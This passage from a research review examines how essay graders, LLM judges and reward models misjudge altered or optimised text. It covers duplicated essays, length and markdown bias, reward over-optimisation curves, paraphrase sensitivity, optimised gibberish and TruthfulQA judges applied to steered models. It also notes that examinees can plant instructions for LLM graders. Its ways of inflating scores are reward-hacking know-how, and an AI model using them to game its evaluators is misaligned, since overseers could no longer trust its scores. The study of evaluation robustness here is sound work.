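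Kabra and colleagues also had 200 people score altered answers from eight of the tests. In every test, most people scored the altered version lower than the original, from 69% for shuffled sentences to 92% for song lyrics. The average drop was 16% for repeated lines and 40% for broken grammar. Some raters saw the original's score before giving their own, so the sizes of the drops are rough, but the direction is clear enough.

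*My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why the neural graders missed what people noticed. The researchers examined SkipFlow and Memory-Nets with integrated gradients, a method that divides an essay's score among its words by moving the input in small steps from an empty essay to the real one and adding up each word's contribution along the way. They then kept only the words with the largest contributions. In one example, an essay cut to 40% of its words, which no longer formed sentences, got 21 out of 30 from SkipFlow, while the original had got 20. Memory-Nets gave its own cut-down version the same 18 as the original. Shuffling every word in an essay changed SkipFlow's scores by about 7% and Memory-Nets' by about 1%. Parekh and colleagues call this "word-soup" scoring, because the scores depend on which words are present and hardly at all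 on how they fit together.

The newer graders differed from e-rater in what they rewarded. Rare words such as "legerdemain" lowered a BABEL essay's score under Memory-Nets, but would have raised it under e-rater. The way an older grader fails is therefore a poor guide to how its successor will fail.

### Pasting an essay twice

Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested a more modern network at ETS. They trained DeBERTa, a transformer much smaller than today's chatbots, on 15,528 school essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. On another 10,356 essays it reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.87, which is excellent by the usual standard. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than near misses.

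The grader no longer ignored word order. Shuffling all the words in an essay lowered its score by 2.10 points on average. Fancy language didn't raise scores either. Adding three sentences of impressive-sounding nonsense to the end of an essay lowered the score by 0.05, and adding ten words typical of high-scoring essays lowered it by 0.09. But pasting in a second copy of the whole essay raised the score by 0.93 points on average, and a third copy brought the gain to 1.28. Nearly 80% of the doubled essays went up by at least a point after rounding. Tripling helped middling essays most, adding 1.49 points to those that people had scored 3 and almost nothing to those they had scored 6, which had little room to rise.

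The trick that worked best on e-rater in 2001 still worked on a transformer more than twenty years later. This is probably because the transformer's training data, like e-rater's, contained few or no essays with pasted repeats that had received low marks. Shuffling the passages also lowered the score by only 0.06 points. This may be part of the same problem, because a grader that is barely sensitive to how an argument progresses may not detect that the argument has started again. Ravindran and Choi acknowledge that a simple filter could catch exact duplicates, much as e-rater's filters do.

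### An LLM that looks for specific behaviour

Much less was known about graders built on large, general-purpose LLMs. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) described their sensitivity to atypical answers as not well studied. It added that examinees can write instructions to the grader into their answers, hoping it will follow them, which was not a risk with e-rater.

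The most detailed test since then is Walsh and Ivan's (2026) *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*. Their system grades answers to a situational judgment test, which is meant to measure skills such as collaboration and problem-solving. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends clashing over how to run a group project, and write a few sentences on how they would handle it. GPT-5 family models first check the answer for particular features, such as a proposal for resolving the conflict. A regression trained on human ratings from 1 to 5 then combines those features into a score. Spelling, grammar and style are not supposed to affect the score.

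Walsh and Ivan took 545 answers from 318 students, chosen to cover all 30 questions and the full range of scores, then altered the answers and scored them again. The table shows some of the results. Cohen's *d* is roughly the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so a *d* of −0.24 is a fall of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

| Alteration | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
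|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Second copy of the answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Added restatement of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added formulaic sentence | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
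| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Duplication now lowers the score. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but did not raise their scores. The only padding that helped was a stock promise to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", which is arguably relevant. The spread of scores also narrowed when every answer included that sentence, which suggests that it helped weak answers most.

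The system gave answers with a 30% spelling error rate almost the same scores as clean ones. Walsh and Ivan's example of text at that rate reads "These esflts indicape that ofur ecsrind sytv ails rnobstOo speloiVg errgprs." This is a good result for a test of collaboration, but it would be a serious flaw in a judge of fluency. An experimenter who used such a system to check whether steering had damaged a model's prose might see no damage until the text was close to random letters.

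LLM graders don't automatically have this tolerance, either. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models on student essays, without any training on graded examples. The models often marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did. On one set of essays by English learners, even the best model scored an average of 0.66 points too low on a 1-to-5 scale.

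Style slightly affected the scores Walsh and Ivan's system gave. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers at different reading levels and report negligible score differences between versions up to about six school grades apart. Across the whole range, though, the average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. The simplest versions were also the shortest, so the rewriting may have removed some of their content.

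Scores for off-topic answers fell a lot, and fell further when the new question tested a different skill. Even then, 65% of answers scored above the minimum of 1. The scores moved in sensible directions, but without human grades for the altered answers, the experiment can't show whether they moved far enough.

Duplication lowered scores by 0.29 points in Walsh and Ivan's study and raised them by 0.93 in Ravindran and Choi's, but this doesn't show that LLMs have solved the problem, because the two systems differ in almost every way. Walsh and Ivan's answers averaged 54 words, so even a doubled one was short. Their LLM checked for specific behaviour, whereas Ravindran and Choi's DeBERTa model had learned to predict a general essay score. The design may therefore matter as much as the model. *HoWToBench* (2026) tested LLM evaluators on 50 pieces of machine-written text after dropping passages,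 repeating paragraphs or changing the genre. Its own evaluator lowered its scores for all three alterations, but a second one was vulnerable to them.

Walsh and Ivan disclose that they both work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test. They studied one system on one assessment, and recommend that other developers test their own systems the same way. Their results are good evidence that an LLM-based grader *can* resist padding, but little evidence of whether an LLM judge set up quickly with a one-paragraph rubric would.

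### Memorised templates

Shell language may have inflated GRE scores, and influencers and coaching companies now publish it online as fill-in-the-gap essay templates for the Pearson Test of English. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes Pearson's detector for these templates. The detector breaks known templates into pieces and searches each essay for close matches. Then it counts the words that match neither a template nor the question, and a random forest uses these counts to decide whether the essay is heavily templated. Human experts had labelled 55 of the 106 test essays as heavily templated. The detector caught 32 of those and flagged none of the others.

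People find this task difficult too. In a separate exercise, two readings of 4,000 essays agreed on 77.25% of them about whether any templating was present. Most essays in the set did contain some, so two readers who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions, would already have agreed on 58.97%. Kappa expresses how much of the remaining distance the readers covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.7725 - 0.5897}{1 - 0.5897} = 0.446$$

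Samant and colleagues explain that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt at first, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same wording several times. An LLM judge that grades one response at a time can't detect wording repeated across responses. If steering makes a model open every answer with the same elegant paragraph, each answer may deserve a decent grade on its own, and the fault is visible only when the answers are compared.

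Each new version of Pearson's detector caught more templates at first, but its detection rate fell as candidates switched to new ones. A fixed steering vector wouldn't adapt to evade a detector in this way, but an experimenter who keeps trying vectors until one scores well with the judge might unintentionally cause a similar decline.

### Twenty-one judges and the length of an answer

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest set of measurements on general-purpose LLM judges in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks from 21 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. For each judgment, the model picked the better of two responses.

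On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates the judges' ability by 33.8 to 41.3 points and attribute this to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. The best judge by kappa agreed with people 84.9% of the time. If the three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third and that judge's kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.77, rather than the reported 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, the judges have particular trouble recognising when two responses are equally good, as they often are when someone compares neighbouring steering strengths.

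The gap was smaller on other benchmarks. It averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, and about 10 on RewardBench. The judges' rankings also changed. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge's good result on one kind of comparison is weak support for using it on another.

Norman and colleagues report better results on length. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses was below 0.011. They present this as a large improvement on studies from 2023, but warn that they used a single prompt and a single measure.

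The warning matters, because a different measure gives a different answer. In ordinary pairs of responses, length is mixed up with quality, and a weak correlation could hide a preference for padding. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated the two with 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. All five of the judges in this experiment also appear in Norman and colleagues' study:

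| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The columns use different scales, but the judges that appear to have a problem plainly differ from column to column. Fifty pairs is a small sample, and these five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Length bias seems much weaker in recent LLM judges than in older ones, and in some it has vanished or slightly reversed. But an experimenter can't assume that a particular judge has little length bias, and a near-zero correlation on ordinary text isn't enough to establish it.

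Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A steering vector that happened to remove bullet points could therefore lower a model's scores without making its answers worse.

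None of these studies used steered text, and they altered text in different ways than steering does. An essay pasted twice still contains a complete essay, and an answer moved to the wrong question is still a competent answer to a different question. A judge that marks both down could still give too high a score to a response that makes two good points and then repeats one word until it reaches the length limit.

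## Reward models on text unlike their training data

An LLM judge can be given a rubric that mentions loops and gibberish, but a reward model relies only on its training comparisons, which developers usually draw from the responses of one model or a few. The reward model still returns a score for any other text, and the score doesn't show whether the training data included thousands of similar examples or none.

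Suppose every training response had between 50 and 300 words, and within this range each extra 100 words raised people's ratings by half a point. A reward model could fit these data well by learning to add half a point per 100 words. It would then score a 3,000-word answer 13.5 points above a 300-word one, and its training data would include no answers long enough to show whether that was wrong.

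### The over-optimisation curve

Researchers first measured this problem by training language models to write responses that a reward model scores highly, as developers do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Past some point in training, the scores keep rising but the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the decline. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, and tracked the gold score. Best-of-*n* sampling means generating *n* responses and keeping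 the one with the highest proxy score.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response from the optimised model, one takes the logarithm of how much likelier that response is under the optimised model than under the original, and then averages over responses. For best-of-*n*, the standard formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gold scores:

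$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The original model's average score is set at 0. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier downturn. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-*n* gives:

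| Responses to choose from | KL | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

Picking the best of 22,000 responses is no better than picking the best of six, although the winner's proxy score is much higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

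Random error alone can't explain the downturn. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. Choosing higher-scoring responses still raises average quality, but only half as much as it raises the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

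Later work found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the curve's rise and fall.

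Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much additional training data helps. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Their theory limits the achievable gain to roughly the square root of $\log M$ or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. The best gold score in their experiments grew approximately as $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Collecting more preference data of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make a reward model withstand optimisation.

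Both gold models were also reward models, so these experiments measure how far a proxy's scores depart from those of a larger reward model. They don't measure any errors in the gold models' predictions of what people want.

### How much of the reward was length

The gold-model experiments show that the score and the quality diverge, but not which features of the text the score depends on. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined length. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning on three preference datasets, then grouped the responses by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin.

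On WebGPT, a collection of long answers to open questions with human preference labels, training raised the average reward by 0.82. Among answers of similar length, the gain was only 0.02, or 2% of the total. The rest came from answers getting longer, from an average of 100 tokens to 230. The share of the gain not due to length was 27% on a set of dialogues and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

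The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting model beat the original in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, compared with 58% for a model trained with the learned reward. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may favour length themselves. But length alone doesn't explain their choices, because picking the longest of eight responses from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though those responses were longer than the length-trained model's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on KL divergence kept the length-trained model from padding by repetition, so it had to learn to give more detail.

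Balancing the WebGPT training pairs by length reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little besides length on that dataset. Another change to the training reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to 0.35 without hurting accuracy, so such a strong dependence on length isn't inevitable. The most useful part of this work for a steering experiment is the method of grouping answers by length. If a steering vector raises the average reward but not the reward among answers of similar length, it may only have made the answers longer.

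### The same meaning in other words

A reward model can also fail on text that nobody has optimised. Rewording a response is sometimes enough, and how badly this affects the score depends partly on how the reward model computes it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs. An explicit reward model is the standard kind, which computes its score from an internal vector. An implicit one is a language model trained directly on preferences, whose score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on how much likelier the training has made that response:

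$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model after training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor unrelated to the $\beta$ in the over-optimisation curves.

The two designs generalize differently. When training raises an explicit model's score for a response, it also raises the scores of responses with similar internal vectors. Those vectors carry a lot of information about meaning, so a paraphrase's score usually rises too. Training an implicit model makes particular tokens more likely at particular points. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each point sum to one, so a synonym that could have appeared there may become less likely.

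In a small experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned to prefer the wording of the chosen responses, so their ranking reversed when the wording changed.

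The main experiments used six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows how often each design ranked the better response first:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
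| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better than implicit ones on new wording, but among models trained on chat, the implicit ones did better on new subjects. The last row is the most worrying for anyone using a reward model trained in another field, because both designs were about 97% accurate on familiar maths problems but close to chance on chat and code.

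Steering can cause either kind of change. A vector for a formal tone mostly changes the wording, while one that turns every answer toward suspension bridges also changes the subject. Choosing one of these designs isn't enough to guard against both.

### Testing whether a change lowers confidence

Accuracy changes only when a reward model switches which response it prefers, so it misses cases where the model still picks the better response but with much less confidence. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss of confidence. For each pair of responses, it computes the Bradley-Terry probability that the better one wins, before and after changing the prompt or the responses. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the loss for that pair is 0.10.

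They use a permutation test to check whether the average loss could be due to chance. If the change had no systematic effect, a gain of 0.10 would be as likely as a loss of 0.10. They therefore flip the signs of the losses at random many times and count how often the new average is at least as extreme as the real one. If this happens in 4 of 999 rounds, the *p*-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. They also report an effect size, the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses, because a tiny loss can be statistically significant in a large sample.

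They tested 26 reward models on pairs of chat responses. Counting the significant losses in their table of results gives this:

| What changed | Change | Models with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Quotation marks and similar emphasis | 2 |
| Prompt | Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 |
| Prompt | Typing errors | 11 |
| Prompt | Irrelevant username | 12 |
| Prompt | Irrelevant web link | 13 |
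| Responses | Longer version | 4 |
| Responses | Markdown formatting | 9 |
| Responses | Translation into a longer, formatted version | 11 |
| Responses | Synonyms | 20 |
| Responses | Translation | 22 |

Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed under both prompt changes and response changes, but their table shows significant losses of both kinds for only 15 models, and of at least one kind for 22. Either way, most of the models were sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter much. Some of the loss under synonyms may be justified, though, because an ill-fitting synonym can make a good sentence worse.

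Four models had no significant losses of confidence, but a reward model with low confidence on every pair has little to lose. This kind of audit is therefore meaningful only alongside ordinary accuracy.

The losses were much smaller for maths and code than for chat and safety questions. Steering experiments often concern tone, persona or sentiment, so they tend to be more like the chat and safety questions, where the losses were larger.

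To test whether the losses matter in practice, the researchers took five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. They used each to train one language model on clean data and another on altered data, and had GPT-5 compare the results. Reward models with higher risk scores tended to produce altered-data models that did worse against their clean-data counterparts, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Ten is a small sample, and choosing the reward models from the two ends of the range probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be across all 26. The result is still some evidence that the losses measured in the audit affect the language models trained with these reward models.

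Generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a score, may handle unfamiliar text better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects comparisons in which generative reward models beat standard ones built from the same language model. In one comparison, the task was to choose among 32 answers to physics questions unlike the training data, and the generative version raised accuracy from about 64% to 73%. But it also raised accuracy on familiar maths problems from about 80% to 87%, so it may simply have been a better judge overall. In the *Reward Auditor* study, translating the responses significantly reduced the confidence of all three generative models.

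### Correcting a reward model for the new mix of text

If a reward model fails because the mix of responses has changed, developers can try to retrain it for the new mix. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without collecting any new human judgments. They reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current model would be likelier to write. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the importance weight is:

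$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the language model is now three times as likely to write the preferred response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times as much in the training loss. If it is half as likely to write each, the pair counts a quarter as much. A reward model of limited size can't fit human preferences on all text, so it should fit them best on the kind of text the language model now writes.

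The experiments again used a gold reward model in place of people. Summaries from a one-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. The rate was 71.4% when the reward model was corrected once during training, and 73.6% when it was corrected twice. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three percentage points.

The weighting may account for less of the improvement than these numbers suggest. Raw importance weights vary widely, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to shrink the differences, which turns a weight of 50,000 into about 1.01. They also changed the KL penalty to keep the language model close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a separate experiment with one run per method, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons, training with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and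 the full method with two corrections won 71.7%. The penalty alone accounted for about 8 of the 12 points gained.

The gold model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, is also a problem. It was one of the 26 models that Zang and colleagues audited, and its confidence fell significantly under six of the ten changes. Some of the improvement could come from learning the gold model's quirks. However, the method also raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts.

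The same correction could in principle adapt a reward model to steered text. Each training response would be weighted by its probability under the steered model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. An experimenter can compute both if the unsteered model wrote the training responses. But public reward models often learn from the responses of many models, whose probabilities the experimenter may not have.

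Reweighting requires the old examples to cover the new kinds of text, and under strong steering they may not. Suppose that an unsteered model gets stuck in a loop once in 100,000 responses, and the steered model in half of its responses. A training set of 20,000 unsteered responses would probably contain no loops. If it contained one, that response would need a weight of about 50,000, and a single human judgment would largely determine how the reward model scored loops. Flattening the weights would prevent this, but it would also remove nearly all the correction. New human judgments therefore seem unavoidable for degenerate text.

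### Unusual text and optimised text

Reward models don't overrate all strange text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that random tokens, which are about as unlike ordinary answers as text can be, averaged −3.42 on a top-ranked reward model, while good answers from GPT-5 averaged 17.48. Gibberish optimised against the same reward model scored far above GPT-5's answers, because the optimisation found the reward model's errors and kept those that raised the score.

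Unusual text and text optimised against the judge therefore pose different risks. A low score for random tokens is weak evidence that a reward model can withstand optimisation, and a successful attack doesn't show that the model would overrate a response stuck in a loop. Unusual text can still score too high by accident. Ravindran and Choi's neural grader, for example, gave a school essay a higher grade when it was pasted in twice. An experimenter has to check whether the reward model overrates each kind of text.

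The experiments above used unsteered models, so how far they apply to a steering experiment depends on how the experimenter chose the vector. If the experimenter uses a difference-of-means vector at a strength fixed in advance, the reward model doesn't influence the text, and the main risk is that the text is unlike the reward model's training data. Choosing the vector or strength by its average reward adds some optimisation against the reward model. Averaging over many prompts cancels much of the random error but not a consistent bias towards long answers, so the search will tend to pick vectors that lengthen answers.

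Optimization pressure on the reward model is strongest when an experimenter trains the steering vector to raise the reward, or adjusts activations during generation to raise it. Because the reward is then the objective, a high value shows mainly that the optimization worked. Showing that the text improved requires separate evidence, preferably ratings of the same steered responses by people who don't know their reward scores.

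An experimenter can't use the over-optimisation curves to determine which steering strength is safe. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for a similar change in gold score, and they warn against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A steering vector could make either kind of change, so the same KL value could reflect harmless rewording with one vector and serious exploitation of the reward model with another.

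Scoring the text with a second reward model that wasn't used to choose the vector is an easy partial check. It can expose errors specific to the first model, but reward models also share weaknesses. In the audit by Zang and colleagues, 20 of the 26 reward models became less confident when synonyms replaced the original words. Two reward models may therefore both give a steered response a high score because of the same error.

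## The TruthfulQA and persona judges, used on steered text

Steering researchers usually score text with an existing judge and rely on the accuracy that its developers measured on unsteered text. They have used the judges for TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, this way since at least 2023. Judges of personality traits add another problem, because researchers often use them to remove broken text before scoring the rest.

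### What the TruthfulQA judge learned from

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to elicit popular misconceptions from language models, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, count an answer as truthful if it contains no false claims, so "I have no comment" is truthful, as is a true statement that doesn't address the question.

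Human grading was expensive, so they also fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to label answers true or false. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers that they had written themselves and about 15,500 answers from language models that they had labelled by hand. The models came from four families. To estimate how the judge would do on a new family, they left each family out of the training data in turn and tested the judge on its answers. They also tested it on answers from a person. The table compares the judge with a trivial rule that labels every answer false:

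| Source of the answers | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "false" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, four sizes | 88.4–96.2% | 63.2–79.6% |
| Largest GPT-3, long-form prompt | 79.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-Neo/J, four sizes | 83.1–93.5% | 56.4–73.3% |
| GPT-2, two sizes | 89.1–91.9% | 64.6–70.5% |
| UnifiedQA, four sizes | 86.8–91.1% | 42.0–50.3% |
| A person | 89.5% | 6% |

This is a good judge, but the last row is less impressive than it looks. Because 94% of the person's answers were true, labelling every answer true would have been more accurate than the judge. The judge was weaker on long answers, especially ones that mixed true and false statements or added qualifications. Lin and colleagues also report a strong bias towards labelling longer answers as informative.

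The judge's training data included every question, so these tests cover new models but not new questions. That suits a steering experiment, where the steered model answers the same 817 questions. But all the models tested were unsteered, so the table can't show how the judge handles the kinds of answers that only steering produces.

### Inference-Time Intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used this kind of judge to score a steered model. Attention heads are the components of a layer that move information between tokens. The researchers looked for heads whose outputs differed between true and false answers. While the model wrote, they shifted the outputs of the most informative heads towards the average for true answers. They found the directions for these shifts using half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

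Their headline result is that steering raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. These figures are actually the truthfulness rate multiplied by the informativeness rate, which comes from a second judge:

| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
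| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

Without the informativeness judge, a model could get a perfect score by declining every question. This was a risk here because the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and stronger steering made that reply more common. Dividing the product of the truthfulness and informativeness rates by the truthfulness rate gives the informativeness rate, which fell from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna but stayed above 97% for Alpaca.

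Multiplying the two overall rates can still overstate the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. If half the answers are refusals and the other half are informative falsehoods, each rate is 50% and the product is 25%, even though no answer is both. In the original TruthfulQA study, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers was truthful 58.1% of the time and informative 63.3% of the time. The product is 36.8%, but only 21.4% of the answers were both. The error can only be small in Li and colleagues' results. If 88.6% of steered Vicuna's answers were truthful and about 83.5% were informative, the product is about 74%, and at least 72.1% must have been both.

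Li and colleagues also graded steered and unsteered answers from LLaMA-7B by hand, without knowing which were which. They found that the judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but didn't favour the steered answers. They say this is because their steering doesn't drastically change the style of the text. Blind grading is the right kind of check here because it includes steered text. But they describe it in only two sentences, with no sample size or agreement rate, and it covered LLaMA-7B rather than the Alpaca model behind the headline result.

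### What the steered answers look like

The appendix to *Inference-Time Intervention* lists LLaMA-7B's answers before and after steering, apparently sorted by the judge's verdicts. One group of questions describes a person who shares a first name with someone more famous. When asked for the surname of a venture capitalist called Steve, the unsteered model answered "Steve Jobs", but the question meant Steve Jurvetson. The steered model wrote that Steve Jobs was the co-founder of Apple and the CEO of NeXT. This counts as truthful because the sentence is accurate, though it still names the wrong person. Steering turned eight of the 23 answers in this group from false to true, but none of the eight gives the right name, and one is just the word "Jennifer".

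Some verdicts are wrong. The steered model said that Auckland is the capital of New Zealand and that Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart, and the list counts both statements as true. The model also said, correctly, that Avril Lavigne was born in Belleville, Ontario, in 1984, but the list counts this as false.

Mistakes like these probably don't explain most of the gain. Across the 19 combinations of model and prompt in the original study, the judge's overall truthfulness rate was always within 5.2 points of the human rate, while Alpaca's rate rose by 34 points. The judge would have to be far less accurate on steered text for error alone to produce that rise.

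The meaning of the gain is less certain. The multiple-choice test needs no judge, because it checks whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Steering improved Alpaca's accuracy on it by only 4.1 points. The judged and multiple-choice scores can legitimately differ, since a model can avoid a falsehood in its own words while still ranking the fixed answers in much the same order. But together with the Steve Jobs example, the small gain suggests that steering made the model better at avoiding false statements than at finding the right answer. Treating the judged gain in truthfulness as a gain in correct answers would therefore overestimate the effect.

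### The replacement judges

By February 2024, OpenAI had withdrawn the engine behind the original judges. The Hugging Face account allenai hosts two replacements built on Llama 2, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. According to the model card, they should work for new models on TruthfulQA's fixed set of questions but may fail on new questions. In the example for the informativeness judge, the judge marks "I have no comment" as unhelpful.

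Researchers still use these judges on steered text. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues reported in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) that their method raised the combined score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 51.8 to 80.3. They describe the judges as "released with the benchmark", although the replacements came years later. They had 23 people rate 296 responses, but all of those came from AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, so the ratings provide no direct evidence about the truthfulness scores. They also chose each method's steering strength by taking the highest score on the test questions, so the judges' scores determined which strength was used.

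One of their examples shows why a human check would have helped. The question is who really collects the baby teeth that children leave under their pillows, and the correct answer is parents. A model steered with another method answered that there is no evidence that anyone collects them, that the idea is a myth, and that some people may collect them. The judges marked this muddled answer as both true and informative.

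*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) relies even more heavily on the same judges. It omits separate measures of text quality on TruthfulQA, on the grounds that nonsense would score poorly for informativeness. That may hold for obvious gibberish, but an informativeness judge is trained to recognise informative answers rather than broken text, and the original one tended to give longer answers higher scores. Scoring a few hundred deliberately broken answers would test the assumption with little effort.

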